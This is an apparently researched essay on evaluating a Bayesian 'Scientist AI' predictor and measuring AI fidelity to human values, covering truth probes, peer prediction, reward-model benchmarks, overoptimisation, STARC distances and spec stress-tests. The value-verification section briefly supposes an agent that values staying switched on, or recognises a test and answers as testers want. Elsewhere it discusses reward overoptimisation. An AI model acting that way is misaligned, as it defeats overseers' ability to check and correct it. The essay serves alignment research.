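Good pairs are hard to design. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) searches the activations of small language models for the difference between true and false statements. It uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and avoids negations because they activate a separate feature that is easy to confuse with truth. A claim and a report of it also differ in length, grammar and whether they name a source. Testers would need control pairs to show that these differences don't explain the model's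 answers.

The Scientist AI design allows another consistency check. The Predictor can answer a query directly, or it can use statements that might bear on the query, proposed by a component called the Explainer. In the second method, the Predictor estimates the probabilities of those statements and averages over them. For an exact posterior, the two methods agree. Suppose the Predictor directly gives compound C a 0.3 probability of being toxic. The Explainer proposes that C damages liver cells, and the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.5. The Predictor also gives toxicity a probability of 0.8 if C damages liver cells and 0.2 if not, which averages to 0.5. At least one of the Predictor's four answers must be wrong. Testers could run this check on any query the system can handle, including questions about harms nobody recorded.

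Minimal pairs would expose a Predictor that merely repeats its sources. They are less useful against the human simulator, which gives the answer a person would reach. Most people reject the flat-Earth claim but accept that someone made it, so the simulator answers both queries correctly. Testers could also ask whether people who examined all the available evidence would conclude that the claim is true. It would be suspicious if the Predictor always gave the same answer to this question as to the claim itself, even where the evidence could easily mislead people. A Predictor that sometimes gave different answers could still be wrong about which claims are true.

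### Coherence and truth

Every probability distribution passes every coherence check, so a perfect score shows at most that a model matches some posterior. For instance, the two models of the clinic are equally coherent but disagree about unreported harm.

Burns, Ye and colleagues nevertheless tried to use coherence to find truth inside language models, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. They then fitted a linear probe that assigned the statements probabilities p₁ and p₂, by minimising

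(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term of the loss rewards consistency, and the second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The method uses no correct answers. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. The loss is the same if "true" and "false" swap places, so the researchers needed further information to determine which was which.

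*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that other features can minimise the loss as well as truth does. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter b, by outputting 1 and 0 for the two statements when the question has the property and 0 and 1 when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. The probe can only use features that the activations encode in a suitable form, but truth may not be the most prominent of them.

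Their experiments confirmed this. When they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, the probe mostly learned which word was present, not whether the review was positive. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it often learned her opinion. The second result is more worrying for a guardrail because the opinions of people in a text can be as consistent as the facts, and no coherence check can separate the two.

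Newer methods perform better but have a similar limitation. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues searched for logically consistent answers that a language model could easily predict from one another. Training on these answers worked about as well as training on the correct ones on several benchmarks, including one about common misconceptions. The method failed when the target was an arbitrary taste for poems that mention the sun, because that concept wasn't prominent in the model. People can answer the questions in all of these benchmarks. On questions that people systematically get wrong, the most prominent consistent concept might be what people believe rather than the truth.

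### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Testers can use questions whose answers will arrive later, or that only experts can judge, as substitutes for questions that nobody can ever answer. They train or adjust the model using answers that are easy to check, then score it on these substitutes.

GPQA, a benchmark that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, while skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. Developers could tune a model using only the non-experts' judgments and then score it with the experts' answers.

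Models often generalise well across gaps like this. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase et al., 2024) trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, with difficulty judged by measures such as school grade. The models often did nearly as well as models trained on the hard questions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (OpenAI, 2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With an added loss term that encouraged confidence in its own answers, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks and did much better than the weaker model, partly because it didn't copy that model's mistakes. The paper cautions that human mistakes may be much easier for future models to imitate than the small model's mistakes were for GPT-4.

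To rely on such results, testers have to assume that errors don't become much more common or more serious when answers can't be checked. If a model makes no serious errors on 300 randomly chosen questions, its rate of serious errors on questions of that kind is probably below 1%. That rate may not hold for uncheckable questions, because an answer is usually hard to check when the evidence is missing or misleading, which also makes the question harder for the model. At the clinic, a model could be excellent at recognising the harms that people report and useless at recognising the rest.

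The two reporters from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge are an extreme case. A reporter that imitates a non-expert will fail on questions an expert can check, but one that imitates the expert will pass and be wrong only where the expert is also wrong. Better checking can therefore rule out imitation of weaker judges, but not of the best judges available. A steady trend across months of delay or levels of expertise wouldn't reveal a sudden failure beyond the longest delay or highest level tested.

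Bengio and colleagues suggest a version of this test for their design, in which the system answers factual queries in areas where its training data contained mostly claims. Developers could create such an area deliberately, for instance by leaving the laboratory measurements for 500 compounds out of the training data while keeping everything people had written about whether those compounds were toxic. They could then compare the Predictor's answers with the measurements. If its answers followed popular opinion even where the remaining evidence clearly contradicted it, the factual queries wouldn't have their intended meaning. Smaller errors would be harder to interpret, because P_n itself could be mistaken without the measurements. Success would support using the system for other compounds, but relying on it for questions about people's intentions would be a much larger step, because there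 are no measurements of intentions to check its answers against.

### Scoring against other judges

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding each forecaster for how closely they predict the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters. If you expect that group to be accurate and can't predict its mistakes, your best guess of its answer is also your best estimate of the truth. On questions with known answers, forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded by an ordinary proper score. The paper also uses the method to estimate how different policies would affect Covid-19 deaths. Those estimates can't be checked against a known answer, because each country follows only one set of policies.

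However, honest answers don't always get the best score. Suppose two forecasters each see ten different flips of the same coin. One sees seven heads, so her honest answer is 0.667. She expects the other forecaster to have seen 6.67 heads on average, but the uniform prior pulls his answer towards 0.5, so she predicts he will answer 0.639. If she expects him to make the same adjustment, her best answer drops to 0.616, and if both keep repeating this reasoning, their answers approach 0.5. A system trained hard on the score might end up answering this way, even though people in experiments may not.

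Two Predictors trained on the same data wouldn't have this problem, because neither would have private evidence. Shared mistakes would be a greater danger. If both took "harm" to mean what people would notice, each would get a perfect score for predicting the other.

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which he introduced in 2004, deals with private evidence by asking for two things. Respondents give their own answer and predict how common each answer will be. An answer then earns

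ln(actual share of respondents giving it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. An answer does well if it is more common than people expected. Honesty pays because people tend to treat their own answer as evidence about everyone else's, so those who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than others do.

For example, suppose a large number of people each see one flip of a coin, with a uniform prior over its bias. Those who see heads predict that two thirds of the others will report heads, and those who see tails predict one third. If everyone else is honest, someone who saw heads can expect to score 0.77 higher by reporting heads than by reporting tails.

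This result requires a large group, a shared prior, and private evidence that bears on other people's answers in the same way for everyone. Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If everyone swapped "heads" and "tails" in both their answers and their predictions, their scores wouldn't change. The score rewards respondents for conveying information, but it can't establish that the words have their usual meaning.

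Prelec, Seung and McCoy used the same idea in 2017 to find correct answers that only a minority knows. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know it isn't expect most people to say yes too, so "no" gets more votes than people predict. Across several kinds of question, choosing the surprisingly popular answer produced about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. But the method requires that at least some respondents know the truth, so it wouldn't reveal a theft that fooled every observer.

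Related methods, known as peer prediction, also work with language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Qiu, Carroll and Allen had a small model score each answer by how much it helped to predict other models' answers to the same question. They then used the scores to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model previously trained to be untruthful. This restored most of the model's lost truthfulness, even when the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. The method works because informed, honest answers, unlike independent lies, usually help to predict each other.

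Models that make the same mistakes, or coordinate false answers, break that condition. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked at random among three wrong choices, they would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

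Disagreement between Predictors is much easier to interpret than agreement. If two Predictors trained towards the same P_n give a harm probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, at least one of them differs from P_n's value by 0.1 or more. Developers could train several Predictors from independent starting points and withhold any answer on which they differed substantially. This would catch errors that vary between training runs, but not errors that the data, the network design or the training method produces every time.

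## Measures of fidelity to human values

All the tests so far measure closeness to a posterior, which a prior and data define exactly even when nobody can compute it. Nobody has an equally exact definition of human values. Researchers can still measure how well an AI system matches what people want, and most of their methods resemble one of the posterior tests. The methods differ mainly in whether they compare the system with people's choices, an artificial set of values, survey answers or a written document.

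### Predicting people's choices

Developers often turn a language model into an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score answers. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The most common test of a reward model is whether it predicts human choices outside its training data.

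Scores and choices are usually linked by the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂,

probability that a person prefers answer 1 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A lead of one point gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Training minimises the average of

ln(1 + exp(score of the rejected answer − score of the chosen answer))

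This is the log loss of the predicted choice, so computing it on new comparisons is a held-out likelihood test, with people's choices as the outcomes.

Most benchmarks report accuracy instead, which is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Accuracy ignores how confident the prediction was. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B:

| Predicted probability that a person prefers A | Accuracy | Expected log loss (nats) |
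|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 70% | 0.685 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.611 |
| 0.99 | 70% | 1.389 |

If 70% of people prefer one response in a pair, no reward model can exceed 70% accuracy in predicting their individual choices, so a low score can reflect disagreement among people as well as a poor model. Accuracy is also the same for any predicted probability above 50%, whereas log loss is strictly proper, so its expected value is lowest when the model predicts 70%.

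*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas. In most areas, the model has to give its highest score to the one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The best model tested averaged 84.1%. It got 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on checking whether answers follow precise instructions, such as a request to avoid the letter u.

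Scores have risen little since. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the best ordinary reward model they compared scored 84.1%. Their system, in which a language model consults grading rules and checking tools before it decides, scored 85.0%, or 86.0% with extra reference material for each question.

Models do better on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can judge an answer's content regardless of its style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a best average of 96.0%. One older model in the same list scored 88.9% on the easy comparisons but 42.1% on the hard ones, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Random guessing would score 50%, so that model was often rewarding style over content.

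These benchmarks contain few questions on which people's values differ. In RewardBench 2, programs check whether answers follow the instructions, two language models must agree on which answers contain factual errors, and Malik and colleagues were cautious about safety questions on which users might disagree. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests preferences that vary from user to user. The best model there, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every area, and the reward model that led the original RewardBench 2 results scored between 67% and 72%. Even perfect prediction of people's choices would not establish that a model captures their values, because what people choose can differ from what they value.

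### Accuracy and training

A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better assistant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF.

Malik and colleagues found that how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its usefulness depends on how developers use the model. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers, a method called best-of-N sampling, their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. The correlation was much weaker when 17 reward models guided reinforcement learning. Models with scores from about 50% to 68% gave similar results, and some high-scoring ones did badly because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained.

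Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain part of this with reward variance, which is how much the scores vary across the answers that the language model is likely to give. If all those answers get nearly the same score, the language model has little to learn from, even if every tiny difference points in the right direction. They proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

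(reward variance)^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also proved, for a simplified language model, that a perfectly accurate reward model can be far slower to learn from than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

To test this, they treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, using different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from a standard dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

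| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on own answers only | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on dataset answers only | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM with smaller differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. Across the six models, the early gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on dataset answers. These figures illustrate the theory but don't establish how common the problem is, because there were so few models and one was built to be an extreme case.

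The result is about how easy a reward model is to learn from, which is separate from its fidelity. The shrunken version of ArmoRM ranks every pair of answers in the same order as the true reward, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate model is always best for best-of-N sampling.

In their tests, the model trained only on dataset answers correctly judged 76% of pairs from the dataset but only 59% of pairs from the language model, which it would have to judge during training. As with posteriors, a good average on the test queries doesn't guarantee a good average on the queries in use.

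### Distances between reward functions

Optimisation makes this mismatch worse, because a system that pursues a learned reward tends to reach situations that the test data didn't cover. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares whole reward functions instead of their predictions on a test set.

In this work, a reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step from state s, through action a, to the next state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected total reward, discounted by a factor γ per step.

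Subtracting one reward function from another would be misleading, because very different functions can rank all policies in the same order. Three changes leave the order as it was:

- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state. What the system gains on entering a state, it loses on leaving.
- S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

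In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by these three changes, so a good distance measure should ignore them.

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first such measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in 2020. It replaces each reward with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the states S and S′ and the action A are random draws from fixed distributions. This removes potential shaping. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted functions, and using a correlation removes the scale. EPIC doesn't remove S′-redistribution.

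STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) removes all three. One version replaces each reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is now the next state that the environment produces, and V is the expected future reward under some fixed policy. It then divides each adjusted function by its overall size and takes half the distance between the results.

For example, suppose an assistant repeatedly chooses between a helpful answer, a refusal and a harmful answer, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In this simple case, the two measures agree:

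| Learned rewards (helpful, refusal, harmful) | Distance from the true rewards |
|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 |

The first learned function is a rescaled and shifted copy of the true one. The second correctly ranks the helpful answer first but ranks harm above refusal, and the third reverses the true ranking. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a distance near 0.5 as typical of unrelated reward functions, but half the distance between two perpendicular vectors of length 1 is about 0.71.

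A small STARC distance comes with a guarantee. Suppose a system changes its policy to one that the learned reward rates at least as highly. The resulting loss of true reward is at most

constant × STARC distance × (highest possible true value − lowest possible true value)

where the constant depends on the environment. This holds however hard the system optimises, while the bound that Wen and colleagues proved for the KL divergence covers only an average over queries. Skalse and colleagues also proved a matching lower limit on the worst-case loss, so a large distance means that some such change would be costly. They showed that EPIC lacks both guarantees.

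Like comparing a network with an exactly computed posterior, computing these distances requires an exact reference. Researchers have one in artificial environments, where they wrote the true reward function themselves. STARC also requires the probability of every result of every action. Nobody has a true reward function for human values or a full set of these probabilities for the real world.

Testers can still compare two learned reward functions. As with two Predictors, a large distance means at least one is wrong, but a small distance may only mean they share mistakes.

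### Gold reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton made up for the missing reference by treating the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as if they were human values. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

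They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score's gain followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. Since the KL divergence is d², a system that moves four times as far from the original model as the best stopping point would lose everything it had gained, if the formula still held there. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with ln d in place of the second d. Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell.

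The proxy and gold scores separate because picking the highest proxy score favours large errors as well as good answers. Suppose the gold scores of the answers follow a standard normal distribution, and the proxy adds an independent error of the same size. This proxy ranks 75% of pairs correctly, but if it picks the best of 16 answers, the winner's proxy score averages 2.50 and its gold score only 1.25. The gold score still rises in this example. It falls only if the very highest proxy scores come mostly from errors, which apparently happened in the experiments.

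Later experiments tested ways to prevent the fall. In 2023 Coste and colleagues repeated the set-up with some labels deliberately wrong. Using several proxies and penalising answers that the proxies scored differently nearly eliminated the fall for best-of-N sampling and reduced it for reinforcement learning.

The ArmoRM experiment by Razin and colleagues has the same design. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on some proxies raised the gold score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the gains from these proxies levelled off sooner, and the gold score could fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the lowest RewardBench score produced the largest rise in the reward that model assigned, but this didn't lead to a higher gold score.

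Like SBC, these experiments have a known answer because the researchers created it. They also test what happens when another system searches for the measure's mistakes, which the posterior tests leave out. But the gold model is a neural network, and another network can probably imitate it more easily than it can imitate people. The gold model also gives the same answer every time, while people disagree and make mistakes. The gap between a proxy and real human values could therefore be larger than the gap these experiments measure. The experiments also can't detect mistakes in the gold model, such as a bias toward flattery learned from human labels, because they treat the gold model's answers as correct.

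### Simulated people

Testers could apply SBC to inferred values by simulating people whose values they know. The Bradley–Terry model can already simulate choices. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) explains that preference learning usually assumes people are noisily rational, meaning they tend to choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. The paper builds on low-rank reward modelling, which represents each person's reward function as a weighted sum of a few basic ones. The weights represent the person's values and are a latent variable, like the coin's θ.

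Suppose there is a single weight w for how much a person cares about honesty compared with kindness, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Each comparison offers a more honest answer and a kinder one, and the person picks the honest answer with probability

1 / (1 + exp(3 − 6w))

This is 50% for w = 0.5 and 86% for w = 0.8. SBC then runs as it does for the coin, with w in place of θ and, say, 20 simulated choices in place of the flips. The tester also ranks the likelihood, to catch a method that ignores the choices.

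SBC checks whether the method infers values correctly if people choose according to the formula. It can't check the formula itself, because it uses the same formula to simulate choices and to infer w from them. Suppose a real person has w = 0.8 but clicks at random on half the comparisons. They would pick the honest answer 68% of the time, and the method would estimate w at about 0.62. Collecting more choices would narrow the posterior around this wrong value. SBC would not reveal the error because none of the simulated people click at random.

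*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared how much each annotator's judgments on a single theme varied with how much random answers would vary. Most annotators were more consistent than chance. Consistency varied gradually across annotators, with no clear division between careful and careless ones, so removing a few bad annotators would not fix the formula.

A better simulator could give each person their own level of attention, and SBC could then check whether a method infers it correctly. But testers would need evidence from real people to know whether this correction was right. Ruhlmann and colleagues could use real cases because experimenters can set the angle of a hatch, but there is no way to fix a person's values at, say, 0.8 before observing their choices.

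### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) wanted a test, like a driving test, that would let a person check an AI agent's values with as few questions as possible. Their basic approach assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each of the person's preferences then rules out some combinations of weights, and the test needs only the questions whose answers don't follow from the others.

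Suppose a person gives honesty a weight h of 2 and kindness a weight k of 1, and consider three possible trades:

| Trade | The person's choice | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 1 unit of honesty, gain 1 of kindness | Refuse | h > k |
| Lose 1 unit of honesty, gain 3 of kindness | Accept | 3k > h |
| Lose 1 unit of honesty, gain 0.5 of kindness | Refuse | h > 0.5k |

An agent that agrees with the person about the first two trades must also agree about the last one, so two questions are enough. Any ratio of h to k between 1 and 3 leads to the same choices in all three cases, so the agent's weights don't have to match the person's exactly.

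Brown and colleagues analysed tests of exact alignment for agents that always choose what is best by their own reward function. They proved that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments. They also developed approximate tests, including some for people who can't write down their reward function, and tried them on small grid worlds and a simulated driving task.

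The test resembles a comparison with a reference posterior on selected queries, but under strong assumptions a pass also covers situations the tester never asked about. If the agent also cared about something the questions left out, such as staying switched on, it could pass both questions and then choose differently when its own operation was at stake. An agent could also recognise the test and give the answers the tester wanted. And when people don't have consistent weights, there may be no correct answers to test against.

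### Agreement with public opinion

Opinion surveys are an easy reference to measure, since a poll of 1,000 people gives each answer's share to within about 3 percentage points. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues put questions from American polls to language models and compared the models' answer probabilities with the shares of people who gave each answer. They used the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. The models' opinions differed from the public's about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

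In 2025 Suh and colleagues trained language models on survey answers from many population groups, which reduced the distance between the models' answers and people's by up to 46% compared with other methods. The improvement carried over to surveys and groups that weren't in the training data.

Some newer reward models also predict a range of opinions instead of a single score. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes one that outputs a distribution of scores for each answer. The paper compares these distributions with repeated human ratings of the same answers. The more people disagreed about an answer, the more often the model's distribution had several peaks. A model that gave only the average rating would not show this disagreement.

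These measures work like a comparison with a reference posterior, but the correct reference depends on whose opinions count. Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, and 90% of one and 10% of the other support some policy. A model that assigns a 50% probability to support matches the population as a whole but is 40 points away from each group. In the coin example, calibration within groups fixed a similar problem because each group had its own correct frequency. Here too, the model can report both groups' views correctly, but that doesn't determine which view a system should act on when it can follow only one.

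Developers often decide whose values a model learns without discussing it, when they choose annotators and a way to combine their answers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that majority votes can under-represent some social groups and that the mix of annotators changes how a trained model behaves. If 30% of people consider a certain kind of post hateful and three random people vote on each post, about 22% of such posts get the label "hateful". With 101 voters, almost none do. Adding annotators with majority voting makes the label more reliable but removes the minority's view from the data.

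*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied this in a dataset of social media posts, each labelled by three people as hateful, offensive or normal. Training on majority labels made a classifier overconfident about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, where the annotators often disagreed. The paper hypothesizes that reward models may have the same problem. With only three annotators per post, a two-to-one split could also mean that one person misread the post.

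### Conformity to a written specification

Some developers write down how they want their models to behave, in documents called model specifications or constitutions. Testers can check a model's answers against these documents. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where the documents give poor guidance. They had language models write requests in which two values from a list of 3,307 conflict. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

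Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests, and each answer was scored from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favoured each value. On more than 220,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly, and on more than 70,000, most of the models diverged substantially. The requests were designed to be difficult, so these figures don't indicate how often the models disagree in ordinary use.

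The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, using the majority verdict of three language models. All five models failed together on 1.1% of random requests from the collection, and on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly with each other. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of faults in the specification, because if five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. Some of their examples support this. When a request could serve either research or harm, refusing goes against the instruction to assume good intentions, while helping goes against the safety rules. But five models from the same company could also fail together because of a shared fault in their training.

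The graders themselves often disagreed about what the specification requires. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48.1% of the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. Pairs of graders agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Graders who flagged answers at random at these rates would agree about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42:

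(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42

The measured failure rate depends heavily on the grading rule. On the requests where OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote of the graders, but 49.4% of the time if a single grader's objection counted as a failure.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and a model provided one. According to o3, the answer followed the specification because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement to be factual. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most disagreements came from different readings of the text rather than carelessness.

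A specification is a looser reference than a posterior, because two models can give different answers that both satisfy it. For example, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to build a gun from household items. Some suggested safer means of self-defence and others offered no alternative, but the graders passed them all. OpenAI could add a rule requiring such suggestions, and graders could then tell the answers apart, but they would still be checking agreement with what the company wrote.

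## Whether human values can supply a comparable target

The case for Scientist AI rests partly on a contrast between posteriors and values. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues emphasise that the system's training objective has a single optimal solution. They also say it seems impossible to state formally what separates right from wrong behaviour without listing every case, and compare the task to writing a law with no loopholes. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of LawZero's plans, add that people revise their values and often hold different ones from each other.

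The contrast suggests an argument about testing:

1. A prior, a model and a body of data determine exactly one posterior.
2. Testers can measure, or at least bound, how far a trained model is from that posterior.
3. Nothing determines human values in this way.
4. Testers can therefore check a predictor trained toward a posterior in a way that they can't check a system trained on human values.

The conclusion depends on three premises, and all of them need qualification.

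### The unwritten prior

For the coin, "θ is uniform between 0 and 1" is a complete prior, and anyone can compute 8/12 from it. For the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule gives a unique answer to any query whose context has a positive probability together with the data. This is true for any prior, but they haven't written one down. They require the prior to give every causal model some probability and intend it to be broad and neutral, for example by favoring shorter descriptions.

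Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, is slightly more specific. He suggests giving a hypothesis a weight proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the length of its description in bits. But L depends on the language used for the description. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that the lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large.

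In the clinic example with unreported harms, no number of reports can correct the prior, so a three-bit difference in the lengths of the models' descriptions would affect the result. The probability of harm in a case without a report would rise from 0.11 to 0.20 if model A's description were three bits longer, and fall to 0.02 if model B's were. When the unknown is a coin's bias, enough flips would outweigh a three-bit difference.

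The dataset is also not yet fixed. Bengio and colleagues specify contextualization "solely at the level of requirements", and the designers may treat some scientific statements as facts. One team might record a published measurement as a fact, while another might record only that a journal reported it. The two teams would then have different datasets and different posteriors.

P_n is currently a family of possible targets, so the developers will have to choose one. The safety argument also depends on that choice being neutral. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could engineer the prior or the data collection so that P_n itself leads to harmful outcomes, but they treat this problem as out of scope.

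### An assumption about convergence

Suppose the developers do choose a prior and a way of labelling the data. Unlike log loss, the training objective they need would have a minimum of zero whatever the data are. If they could compute its value, it would directly measure how far the Predictor is from P_n, at least on average over the training queries.

But Bengio and colleagues state the properties this objective must have without giving a formula. An inconsistency score alone wouldn't be enough, because both of the clinic's models would score zero. The objective also has to reflect the prior and the data, which brings back the problem of computing with them.

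Training also has to approach the minimum, and Bengio and colleagues assume that it does so on the queries the system will receive in use. Their result on epistemic caution follows almost immediately from this assumption. At level 0.1, every failure of caution involves a difference of more than 0.05 between Q and P_n. The assumption implies that differences this large become vanishingly rare, so the failures do too. The proof is correct, but its conclusion is as uncertain as the assumption.

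The assumption also has no timescale. It would be true whether a system needed a month or a million years of training to come within 0.05 of P_n on 99% of queries. Bengio and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how large the error is after a given amount of computation and to test contextualization and caution empirically. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is building the system in steps and evaluating each component at increasing scales.

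Bengio describes a dangerous kind of error that would be particularly hard to measure, in which the network misses a plausible hypothesis. Suppose P_n gives a hypothesis a probability of 10% and the network gives it one in a million. If developers look for errors by drawing 10,000 hypotheses from the network, they have only a 1% chance of seeing that one. Two other kinds of error are less dangerous. The network may have the right hypotheses with slightly wrong probabilities, which developers can estimate from the training loss. It may also take a false hypothesis seriously, which would mostly make a guardrail too cautious.

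Bengio proposes also drawing hypotheses from a more exploratory model and making sure the network has considered every theory in the scientific literature. The network could then miss only theories that people have missed too. This would be an improvement, but it wouldn't measure the distance between Q and P_n.

### A posterior over values

One can treat a person's values as a latent variable and infer them from behaviour, so the claim that nothing determines human values needs qualification. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain what the person does. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir introduced a Bayesian version that starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it on the person's choices.

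The update needs a likelihood, which is the probability that someone with given values would make a given choice. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analyse a common one, called Boltzmann rationality:

probability of action a = exp(β × advantage of a) / (sum of the same expression over all available actions)

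The advantage compares the total reward the person can expect after action a with what they could expect after the best action. The number β measures how consistently the person chooses the best action, from choosing at random when β = 0 to almost always choosing the best action when β is very high. For a single choice between two options, the choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in value multiplied by β.

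Suppose someone chooses between an honest answer and a kind one ten times, and picks the honest one seven times. Before seeing these choices, we think it equally likely that the person values the honest answer one unit more or values both answers equally. With β = 1, the probability of an honest choice is 0.731 if they value the honest answer more and 0.5 if they value both equally. The ten choices are 2.2 times as likely if the person prefers honesty, so the posterior probability of that preference is 0.69.

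This posterior is as exact as the one for the coin. Testers could compare a network's answer with 0.69 or run SBC on simulated people. If the argument requires only a unique mathematical target, human values can supply one.

### Consistency and strength of preference

The calculation took β = 1 for granted. Now suppose that a person picks the honest answer 73% of the time over a very large number of choices. A difference in value of 1 with β = 1 gives

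1 / (1 + exp(−1 × 1)) = 0.73

If we assume that the person is twice as consistent and cares half as much, we get

1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 0.5)) = 0.73

The choices determine the product of the two numbers but not either number alone, so collecting more choices of the same kind won't reveal how strongly the person prefers honesty.

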